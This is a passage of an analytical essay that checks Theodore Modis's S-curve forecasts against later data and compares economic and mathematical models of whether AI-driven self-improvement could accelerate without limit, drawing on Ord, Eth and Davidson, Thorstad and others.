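Modis starts from the claim that natural growth never stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until the grass runs short, and a new product sells faster and faster until most people who want it have it. Every logistic curve looks exponential at first, so he asks how far along the curve a trend can be before the difference shows.

Let *x* be the present level, *M* the ceiling and *p* = *x*/*M* the share of the ceiling reached so far. Let *E* be the level that the early exponential would have reached by now if nothing had slowed it. For a logistic curve, *x* = *E*/(1 + *E*/*M*), which rearranges to *E* = *x*/(1 − *p*). The exponential is therefore higher than the S-curve by

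*E*/*x* − 1 = *p*/(1 − *p*)

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Ceiling divided by present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15% between an S-curve and an exponential, which appears when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential is therefore at no more than 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the present level. Modis rounds this down to 7. He also describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the present level. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap is only 2%, which is much harder to see on a graph.

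The factor of 7.7 is only a minimum, because a trend that still looks exponential could be at 13% of its ceiling, 1% or a millionth.

To put a maximum on a trend's growth, Modis assumes that a trend can't seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its final size. Before then, he compares it to a tree seedling, which an animal can eat or step on. A trend that already matters and still looks exponential would then be between 10% and 13% of its ceiling. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concludes that such a trend can grow only another seven- to tenfold, and says he knows of none for which this would be particularly worrying.

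The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is not a good one. A seedling is vulnerable because it is small compared with a rabbit, not with the tree it might become.

His three examples do not support it well either. He thinks American oil production began to matter in the early 1930s, at 7% of its ceiling, and world population at 8%, both below his own limit. The third example, the number of transistors on a chip, was at 12.5% of its ceiling in 2012, but only because he assumed the number could rise at most eightfold from there.

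Chips are a counterexample to the 10% rule. Modis says transistor counts had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, so they rose about 2,000-fold between 1990 and 2012. By 1990 millions of people already worked on personal computers. Applying the rule then would have put the ceiling at ten times the 1990 count, which chips passed before the end of the decade.

Modis's rule also underestimated growth in Kurzweil's preferred measure, the computing power a dollar buys. The rule allowed a tenfold rise between 2012 and 2024, but by Kurzweil's figures the rise was about 500-fold.

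A sevenfold rise would not always be harmless, in any case. Seven times today's population would be more than 57 billion people.

### How the forecasts turned out

Modis also made several definite forecasts, or drew curves that imply them, and enough time has passed to check them. The forecasts in the table all come from the 2012 chapter, though he fitted the AIDS curve to data that ended in 1988.

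| Quantity | Modis's forecast or curve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Less than 8 times the 2012 level, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | 11-fold rise by 2022 on the largest graphics chips |
| Internet users outside the US and EU | 33% of people after ten years | Above 33% by about 2013, about 70% in 2025 |
| US economic output | Growth slows from 2013 | About 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.9% in the eleven years before |
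| US oil | About 92% of all the oil already produced by 2012 | Yearly output doubled by 2024, to a record |
| World population | Stays below 10 billion until 2100 | 8.2 billion in 2025, with growth still slowing |
| AIDS as a share of US deaths | Ceiling of 2.3% in the late 1990s | Followed the curve until 1995, then fell |

The Internet forecast did worst. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom years over and expected no significant growth outside America and Europe for a couple of decades. At the time, 8% of people outside those regions were online. In his 2012 chapter, he put that share at 18% but still thought the boom had ended.

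Modis expected the share of people online outside America and Europe to reach 33% within ten years, with a slow decade and then a second wave eventually following. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) reports that 2.5 billion people, 35% of the world, were online at the end of 2012. Subtracting American and European users at Modis's own percentages leaves about 31% for everyone else, so his ten-year forecast had nearly come true when the chapter appeared. The slow decade never came. Modis had thought that poorer countries would first need infrastructure, education and a higher standard of living, but cheap mobile phones let people go online without waiting for most of that.

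Asymco also used an S-curve, but its forecast was much more accurate than Modis's. Asymco set the ceiling at 100% of the world's population, while Modis estimated his from the data. If continued at the same rate, Asymco's curve would have reached about 83% in 2025, compared with the International Telecommunication Union's estimate of 74%.

The oil curve matched American production well for decades. Modis puts cumulative production at 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s and about 20% in 1951. A logistic curve through those points passes its midpoint in the early 1970s, and American output did peak in 1970 and then mostly fell for almost forty years. Then drillers learned to get oil out of shale. Output rose from about 6.5 million barrels a day in 2012 to 13.2 million in 2024, well above the 1970 peak of 9.6 million, even though Modis's curve implied that hardly any oil was left to produce.

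Modis correctly forecast that growth in the number of transistors per chip would slow, but the ceiling he predicted was too low. NVIDIA's largest graphics chips went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, doubling roughly every three years, compared with every two years previously.

The economic forecast looks wrong so far, although the years before 2013 included the financial crisis, which makes later growth look better by comparison. American growth is still slower than it was for most of the twentieth century. Modis supported the forecast by showing that an S-curve fitted past output about three times better than an exponential. But a logistic S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so an S-curve can always fit at least as well, whether or not a ceiling is near.

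The S-curve forecast of world population has clearly succeeded. The curve that Modis fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 follows the data closely, and the United Nations' projected peak of 10.3 billion is not far above the curve.

The AIDS forecast was more impressive, because other forecasts made at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that the epidemic's growth would be almost complete by 1994. He later checked this himself with data up to 1998 and found that the epidemic had levelled off by 1995. But deaths fell soon afterwards as better drugs arrived, so the plateau hardly lasted long enough to test the forecast. Modis also found, ten years later, that officials had revised some of his original numbers by up to 80%.

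Modis attributes the levelling off to society's "subconscious collective concern", which he thinks held AIDS in check before effective drugs existed. But a curve can fit the deaths without showing what limited them. He makes a similar claim about American road deaths, which stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people from the mid-1920s to about 1980. The rate has since fallen by about half, which he attributes to people flying instead of driving. Safer cars and seat belts seem a more likely reason, since Americans now drive far more than they did in 1980.

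These cases do little to support the plateau argument's claim about energy. Oil is the only case in the table with an obvious physical limit, and a new technology moved that limit.

### When does a forecast count as wrong?

Some of Modis's other forecasts are hard to score because he allows so many exceptions. In 2007 he fitted two curves to Microsoft's revenue and got very different results. He assumed in one that the company was permanent and in the other that it was temporary, with a fixed total of sales to make. Modis preferred the second and thought Microsoft might have made about half of those sales, which would put yearly revenue near its peak.

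Microsoft's yearly revenue has since risen from $51 billion to $282 billion, more than tripling after inflation. But Modis had allowed an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became "a different species". Its move into cloud computing may have been such a change. He gives no rule for deciding, so no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

Modis similarly used S-curves in 1988 to forecast each fuel's share of world energy, and predicted that natural gas would replace oil. Twenty years later, coal had kept much of the share he had forecast for gas. He interpreted this gap as pressure on the system rather than an error in the curves, and wrote that the pressure would probably lead to protests by environmentalists.

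Modis's forecast of American Nobel prizes at least came with a stated margin of error. The forecast was 18% too low after ten years, and Golden and Zantek (2004) criticised it in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*. Modis replied that 18% was within the error he would expect. His reply was fair only because he could say how large an error would have counted against the forecast.

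### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

Suppose that a quantity starts near zero and, with no ceiling, would grow exponentially to reach 1 today. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 10, it would be at 0.91 today. With a ceiling of 100 it would be at 0.99, and with a ceiling of 1,000 at 0.999. If the measurements can be off by 10%, the forecaster cannot tell which of the three ceilings applies.

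In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) estimated the size of the errors by making about 35,000 fits to simulated data with known ceilings. As a rule of thumb, a forecaster who has data for at least half of the S-curve, accurate to within 10%, can estimate the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. This rule is useful once a trend has begun to slow, but it can't be used to predict whether growth will slow at all, because the forecaster does not yet have data for half the curve.

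Modis's chapter has an example of what can go wrong before then. Besides the population curve for the twentieth century, he fitted one to the past 2,000 years, and he puts the error in its ceiling at up to 75%. He says the population in 2000 was 23% of this ceiling, which would make the ceiling about 26 billion. But the chapter gives the ceiling as 1,750,000,000,000, and 23% of that would be about 400 billion people, so one of the numbers must be a mistake.

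Either way, the longer record gives a ceiling more than twice as high as the twentieth-century record alone does. Modis admits that a forecast for 2700 is closer to fiction than to science. But he does not rule out an enormous population, and cites a calculation by the forecaster Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support a trillion people.

The forecasts also tend to set the ceiling too low. Modis warns that every fitting program is biased this way. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable, but the Nobel forecast was still too low.

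Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain this bias in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021; "sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). Early data contain much information about how fast a quantity is growing but very little about what will slow it, and the reverse is true of data from after the inflection point. A program fitting an S-curve to early data must still produce a ceiling, and it tends to put the ceiling at about twice the present level and the inflection point close to the present. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the limiting factor will set in suddenly.

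They tested this on a simulated logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, using five noisy measurements from before the midpoint. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, it averaged 1.04. Single trials were much less accurate than these averages.

Even perfect data would not always reveal the ceiling. In another of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and then starts to slow. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest one bends, so no earlier measurement can distinguish them. Something like this could happen whenever early buyers differ from later ones, because sales to the first group may reveal nothing about the second. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) describes the usual picture of adoption, which dates from 1962: a few enthusiasts take up a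 new product, most people follow and some trail behind.

Real forecasts have failed in the way that Sandberg and colleagues describe. The geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970, but he also expected a world peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but world production has kept rising. In July 2020 one team predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections.

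Knowing the ceiling from another source helps a great deal. The share of people who catch a disease or use the Internet cannot exceed 100%, which is why Asymco's curve worked better than Modis's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects S-curve forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early, including one about AI. It argues that all exponentials bend eventually, but not necessarily when someone is analysing them, and that the best guide is to understand what produces the trend.

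For computing, physics gives some idea of the ceiling. Epoch AI estimated that current chip technology has room for about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, which would put today's chips at 0.5% of their ceiling. If efficiency follows a logistic curve and is now rising by 40% a year, the 15% gap that Modis looks for would appear in about ten years, and the inflection point would come less than six years after that. Until the gap appears, an S-curve fit would show almost nothing about the ceiling.

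### Can new technologies keep growth going?

In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a claim he never made. Kurzweil had also written in his 2005 book that each technology follows an S-curve, and had argued that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could go no smaller, then switched to transistors and later to integrated circuits. By his count this had happened at least four times in the history of computing, and growth had continued each time. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

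Kurzweil also rejected nearly all of Modis's examples. He argued that road deaths, AIDS and national income are not information technologies, and that the number of people doing anything will obviously level off. Even transistors per chip, he said, track only a single technology. He focuses instead on calculations per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation, and said that their growth was speeding up.

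Better software can also start a new curve. Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

In answer to successive S-curves, Modis argues that a chain of small S-curves forms a large one, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. His 1994 paper *Fractal aspects of natural growth* suggests that any growth process can be divided this way. He adds that growth is slow between waves, which gives people time to adapt.

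Modis's examples show that a chain of S-curves can level off. The number of stable elements is limited, and so is the room for railways in Italy. Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computing too, but he thinks trillions-fold improvements are still to come. They disagree about how far away computing's ceiling is, and Modis's examples cannot settle that.

He does have a method for estimating it. In his model of the large curve, the small curves last longest near the middle and get shorter towards both ends. In his example, a worker who loads computers onto lorries notices that the names on the boxes now change three times as often as they used to, and could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

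Modis applied this to Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before Microsoft replaced it, so he placed it at the midpoint. Vista and Windows 7 each lasted a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, which came out in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. So either the midpoint came later than XP, or the method does not work.

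Shorter product life cycles are also poor evidence against Kurzweil, because accelerating progress would shorten them too. The two views differ on how much each new technology adds. These additions shrink after the midpoint of Modis's large curve but keep growing on Kurzweil's exponential.

### How to tell who is right

The growth rate is a better guide to the height of the ceiling than the shape of the curve. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. If computing power per dollar once grew by 50% a year and now grew by 40%, its growth rate would have fallen by a fifth, and the ceiling would be about five times the present level. A growth rate that has not fallen over several decades is evidence that the ceiling is far away.

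This test assumes that the curve is logistic. David LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, combines hyperbolic growth with a ceiling:

d*y*/d*t* = *k*[*y*(1 − *y*)]²

Here *y* is the share of the ceiling reached. The percentage growth rate is proportional to *y*(1 − *y*)², which rises until *y* is one third. Growth could therefore be speeding up, even in percentage terms, when the ceiling is only three times the present level. LePoire considers this equation suitable for long-term discovery, which resembles AI research more than the spread of a product does.

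The two sides would also have to agree on a measure beforehand. If the pre-2018 trend had continued, the fastest supercomputer in 2026 would be about 100 times as fast as the 2018 trend value, but LineShine, the actual fastest, is only about 12 times as fast. By this measure, growth in computing speed has slowed sharply, as Modis would expect. But Kurzweil could call the new AI data centres, which are much faster in low-precision arithmetic, the next S-curve. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) treats AI itself as a series of such curves.

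Modis's slow periods are the easiest part of his forecast to check. In 2012 he expected chips to enter a slow period of about twenty years, with new growth beginning around 2030. Transistor counts have grown more slowly since then, but an 11-fold rise in a decade is hardly a pause, and by Kurzweil's figures growth in computing power per dollar did not slow at all. So far this evidence favours Kurzweil, but it does not show whether the next change of technology will come in time.

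In his comment on Modis's chapter, Vernor Vinge thought the critical question was how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence would require, and whether progress would get that far. He was less interested in the shape of the curve. Even a low ceiling would not prevent a singularity if it were above the level that superhuman intelligence requires.

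## What would make self-improving AI speed up without limit, and what would stop it?

An S-curve fitted to past growth leaves out what caused the growth. In an intelligence explosion, the cause would be Good's loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Each round increases research capacity, but the remaining discoveries get harder. The loop speeds up without limit only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

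### A model of the loop

The usual model comes from economics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means how efficiently the software uses its computers. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The other two Greek letters decide how the loop behaves:

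- λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work.
- β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29%.

With human researchers and a β above 0, percentage growth keeps falling unless more people go into research. AI researchers are different because they run on computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so *L* becomes *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power. Putting this into the equation and holding *C* constant gives

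d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential if *r* is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year.

| *r* | Type of growth | Level after 10 years | Level after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1.2 | Hyperbolic | 3.1 | infinite in year 50 |
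| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 4.0 | infinite in year 20 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | infinite in year 10 | – |

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the latest time at which such a process can reach infinity: *A*₀^(1 − *r*)/(*k*(*r* − 1)), where *A*₀ is the starting level. It also shows that the process never reaches infinity if *r* is 1 or less and *k* stays within a fixed limit. With the table's values and an *r* of 1.01, reaching infinity would take a thousand years, so an exponent only just above 1 would differ little in practice from an exponent of 1.

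In the model, *A* measures how many AI researchers the computers can run but not how intelligent they are, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Do ideas get harder too fast?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with an imaginary laboratory. The laboratory starts with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two systems.

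Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress gradually slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings happen within eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the one before.

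Eth and Davidson count how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. They also call this number *r*, but it is different from Ord's exponent. It equals λ/β in his notation, and "research return" is a less confusing name. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β.

Researchers can estimate the return before AI does any of the work, by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson collected the estimates below, all but the last from Epoch AI.

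| Field | Research return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic problems) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The last row is the weakest. They calculated it by dividing the typical algorithm's yearly improvement of 28% by 7%, the approximate yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

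Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. Better ways of using a finished model and abilities that efficiency figures do not capture might each double the return, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the loop in their scenario runs without additional computers. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold.

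Other work has not narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. The essay describes the available measures of research effort and results as very imperfect. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies heavily on the same estimates that Eth and Davidson used, so it is not independent confirmation.

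Progress could still be fast with a return below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they suppose that fully automating AI research would shorten this to one month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency in under three months.

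### Would AI researchers run short of computers?

The estimates in the table come from decades in which computing power grew fast along with the number of researchers, so the added computing power may explain some of the progress. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no additional computers, many of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

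Eth and Davidson give several answers to this. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. AI researchers could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With so much labour available, they could check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Or they could concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions for existing models.

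These are sensible suggestions, but Eth and Davidson admit that using them would slow progress. They also point out that each time computers got bigger, researchers could look for algorithms at a new scale, where the easy discoveries were still to be made. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers would have no new scales to explore.

The dispute is over whether research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this using changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour, twice the computing power, or twice both.

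AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one step a hundred times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving that step further has almost no effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other step. A step may also have little room for improvement. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in speed.

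The shortage of computers would be temporary, because better AI systems bring in more revenue and AI companies spend much of it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model, but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

Their main calculation concerns the present, while people still do much of the research. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

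1. The research return. They put it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
2. The proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems.
3. The number of points that the index rises when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. They put it at 6.5.

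The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it at 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. So the loop is not yet strong enough on its own, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The 15% figure is uncertain. One estimate in the same paper is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would raise the research return to about 2.1 and lower the requirement to about 7%, which the loop would already meet. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the requirement would be higher than 15%.

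### Why a minimum time per round prevents an infinity

In the model above, each small improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and he thinks earlier models have neglected it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* includes a similar delay as one of three quantities that determine whether the loop is stable, along with how much a better system speeds up research and how fast improvements get harder.

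An example shows why the delay matters. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and improves by *A*² per unit of time. If the improvement is continuous, *A* reaches infinity at time 1. If it comes in rounds, and each round adds *A*² to *A*, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is much faster than any exponential, but *A* is still finite after every round.

The only way to reach infinity is therefore to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a mathematical singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

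- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet the first condition because they add up to two years. It isn't enough for each round to be shorter than the last, since the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit. The second condition is easy to meet, because adding the same small amount every round is enough.

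The speed of each round of self-improvement matters far more than the size of the improvement. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even one second, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements are, though it can still be faster than any exponential.

Growth of this kind is the normal result when there is a minimum generation time, but without delays it occurs only in a narrow range of cases. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, *A* grows doubly exponentially and never reaches infinity. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

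Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. Some rounds take seconds, such as rewriting the program that tells a model how to use its tools, but an AI system could not keep improving for long this way if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

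Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about the training stage. If software became 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 10 of that gain to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish sooner. They argue that if every run is shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. Ord expects it to stop falling well before it reaches zero.

He describes a course that he considers quite plausible, provided that each round multiplies *A* by about the same factor:

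1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially at today's rate.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and growth speeds up.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. *A* approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off into a plateau.

Nobody can therefore confirm or rule out a mathematical singularity from measurements of growth so far. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, economists might suspect a hyperbola, a curve that heads to infinity as it nears a particular date. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would be finite at every date.

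The choice of measure can also produce an infinity that doesn't imply unlimited ability. If an AI system improves until it makes no mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. Ord points out that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, is a similar measure. It could become infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable at the tested tasks but lacked other abilities that people have.

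### Solomonoff's doublings

Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

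The next table compares this with a case where no doubling can take less than three months and a case where every doubling takes two years.

| Year | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Always 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 4.5 | – | 128 | 4.8 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 5.7 |

The first two columns are identical until year 3.75, so nobody watching the growth could tell before then which one it was following. The three-month minimum prevents infinite speed, but it leaves most of what people would find alarming about the next few years. With the minimum, there are nine doublings by year 5, and computers are 512 times as fast as at the start, compared with less than six times as fast at the steady rate.

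Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of current chip technology can still improve 200-fold. If computer speed could also rise only 200-fold, growth in the middle column would stop sooner, between year 4.5 and year 4.75. At the steady rate, computers would reach the same ceiling after about 15 years.

Real chip-making would be much slower than in Solomonoff's model. Faster thinking does not shorten the time it takes to build a factory, and Ord notes that each generation of chips has needed more researchers and more money than the last. The model fits software better, since developers can replace a program without building anything physical.

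### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The most thorough recent criticism is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). Thorstad, a philosopher, is willing to assume that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that AI systems would then improve themselves until they were quickly orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he raises five objections.

Thorstad's first objection is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Very few things grow hyperbolically for long, and he uses von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population as a warning. Ord replies that a hyperbola only has to describe part of the growth better than an exponential does. That is easier to defend, but it is also much weaker than what Thorstad's opponents often claim.

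Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold.

The model already accounts for this effect through β. Thorstad's chip example supports the other side. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is a research return of about 5, far above the threshold. Eth and Davidson give a similar figure for AI chips, though they think it may be somewhat too high.

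The same figures weaken part of his criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort spent improving it divided by the effort needed for one more unit. Bostrom supposed that a more intelligent system would supply proportionally more effort and need proportionally less of it per unit. This makes *r* equal to 2, and on his figures intelligence reaches infinity in 18 months. He based the fall in difficulty on Moore's law, assuming that research effort had been roughly constant.

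Thorstad correctly objects that the effort needed for a doubling had risen 18-fold, and concludes that progress had been getting harder. But a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per additional transistor had fallen enormously. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, correcting Bostrom's assumption only lowers *r* from 2 to about 1.8.

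Thorstad also objects that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in all five.

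Ord has a good reply for chess and Go, where researchers measure playing strength by Elo rating, a logarithmic scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither Elo nor the odds is obviously the right measure. Ord also shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm never changes whether growth reaches infinity, though it can change whether growth looks exponential.

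This reply does not cover weather forecasts. A more general reply is that the software loop does not depend on intelligence growing in proportion to computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, and λ accounts for their achieving less than twice as much. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the claim that the result would be a vastly superior mind, because a million copies of an ordinary researcher might never have the idea that a brilliant one would. Ord himself doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at tasks where no program can check the answer.

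Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Experiments, training runs and chip factories could all be bottlenecks. The workarounds Eth and Davidson suggest are untested.

His remaining objection is that energy, money and the size of atoms limit every path to better AI. This is true, but it does not show that the limits are close to human ability.

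Thorstad also rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers cited Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than average but helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many people at least as intelligent as Turing could not have done what he did. The estimates of the research return are better evidence than Chalmers had, but they also describe the past, and the return could fall later.

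### A plateau after an explosion

Both sides of this dispute agree that the acceleration would eventually end. Eth and Davidson write that the research return has to fall to zero at the physical limits of software, and Ord's fourth phase is a plateau. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that frictions usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before growth becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research. Thorstad allows that ideas becoming harder to find may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

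In mathematical terms, an explosion and an S-curve are compatible. Ord takes any equation for runaway growth, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) − *f*(*A*)²/*K*

Growth is almost indistinguishable from an explosion while *f*(*A*) is small compared with *K*, but it stops as *f*(*A*) approaches *K*. As with LePoire's equation, the percentage growth rate can rise for a long time before it falls.

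Researchers disagree partly about how capable AI could become before its progress levels off. Ord lists several possible limits: intelligence itself, the available resources, silicon chips, neural networks, the training data, or some weakness in the AI system that starts the process. Thorstad suspects that some limits are close, since computer scientists have been working on search methods and neural networks for a very long time. Eth and Davidson expect a lot of room for improvement, because humans are probably the first species intelligent enough to do science rather than the most intelligent species possible.

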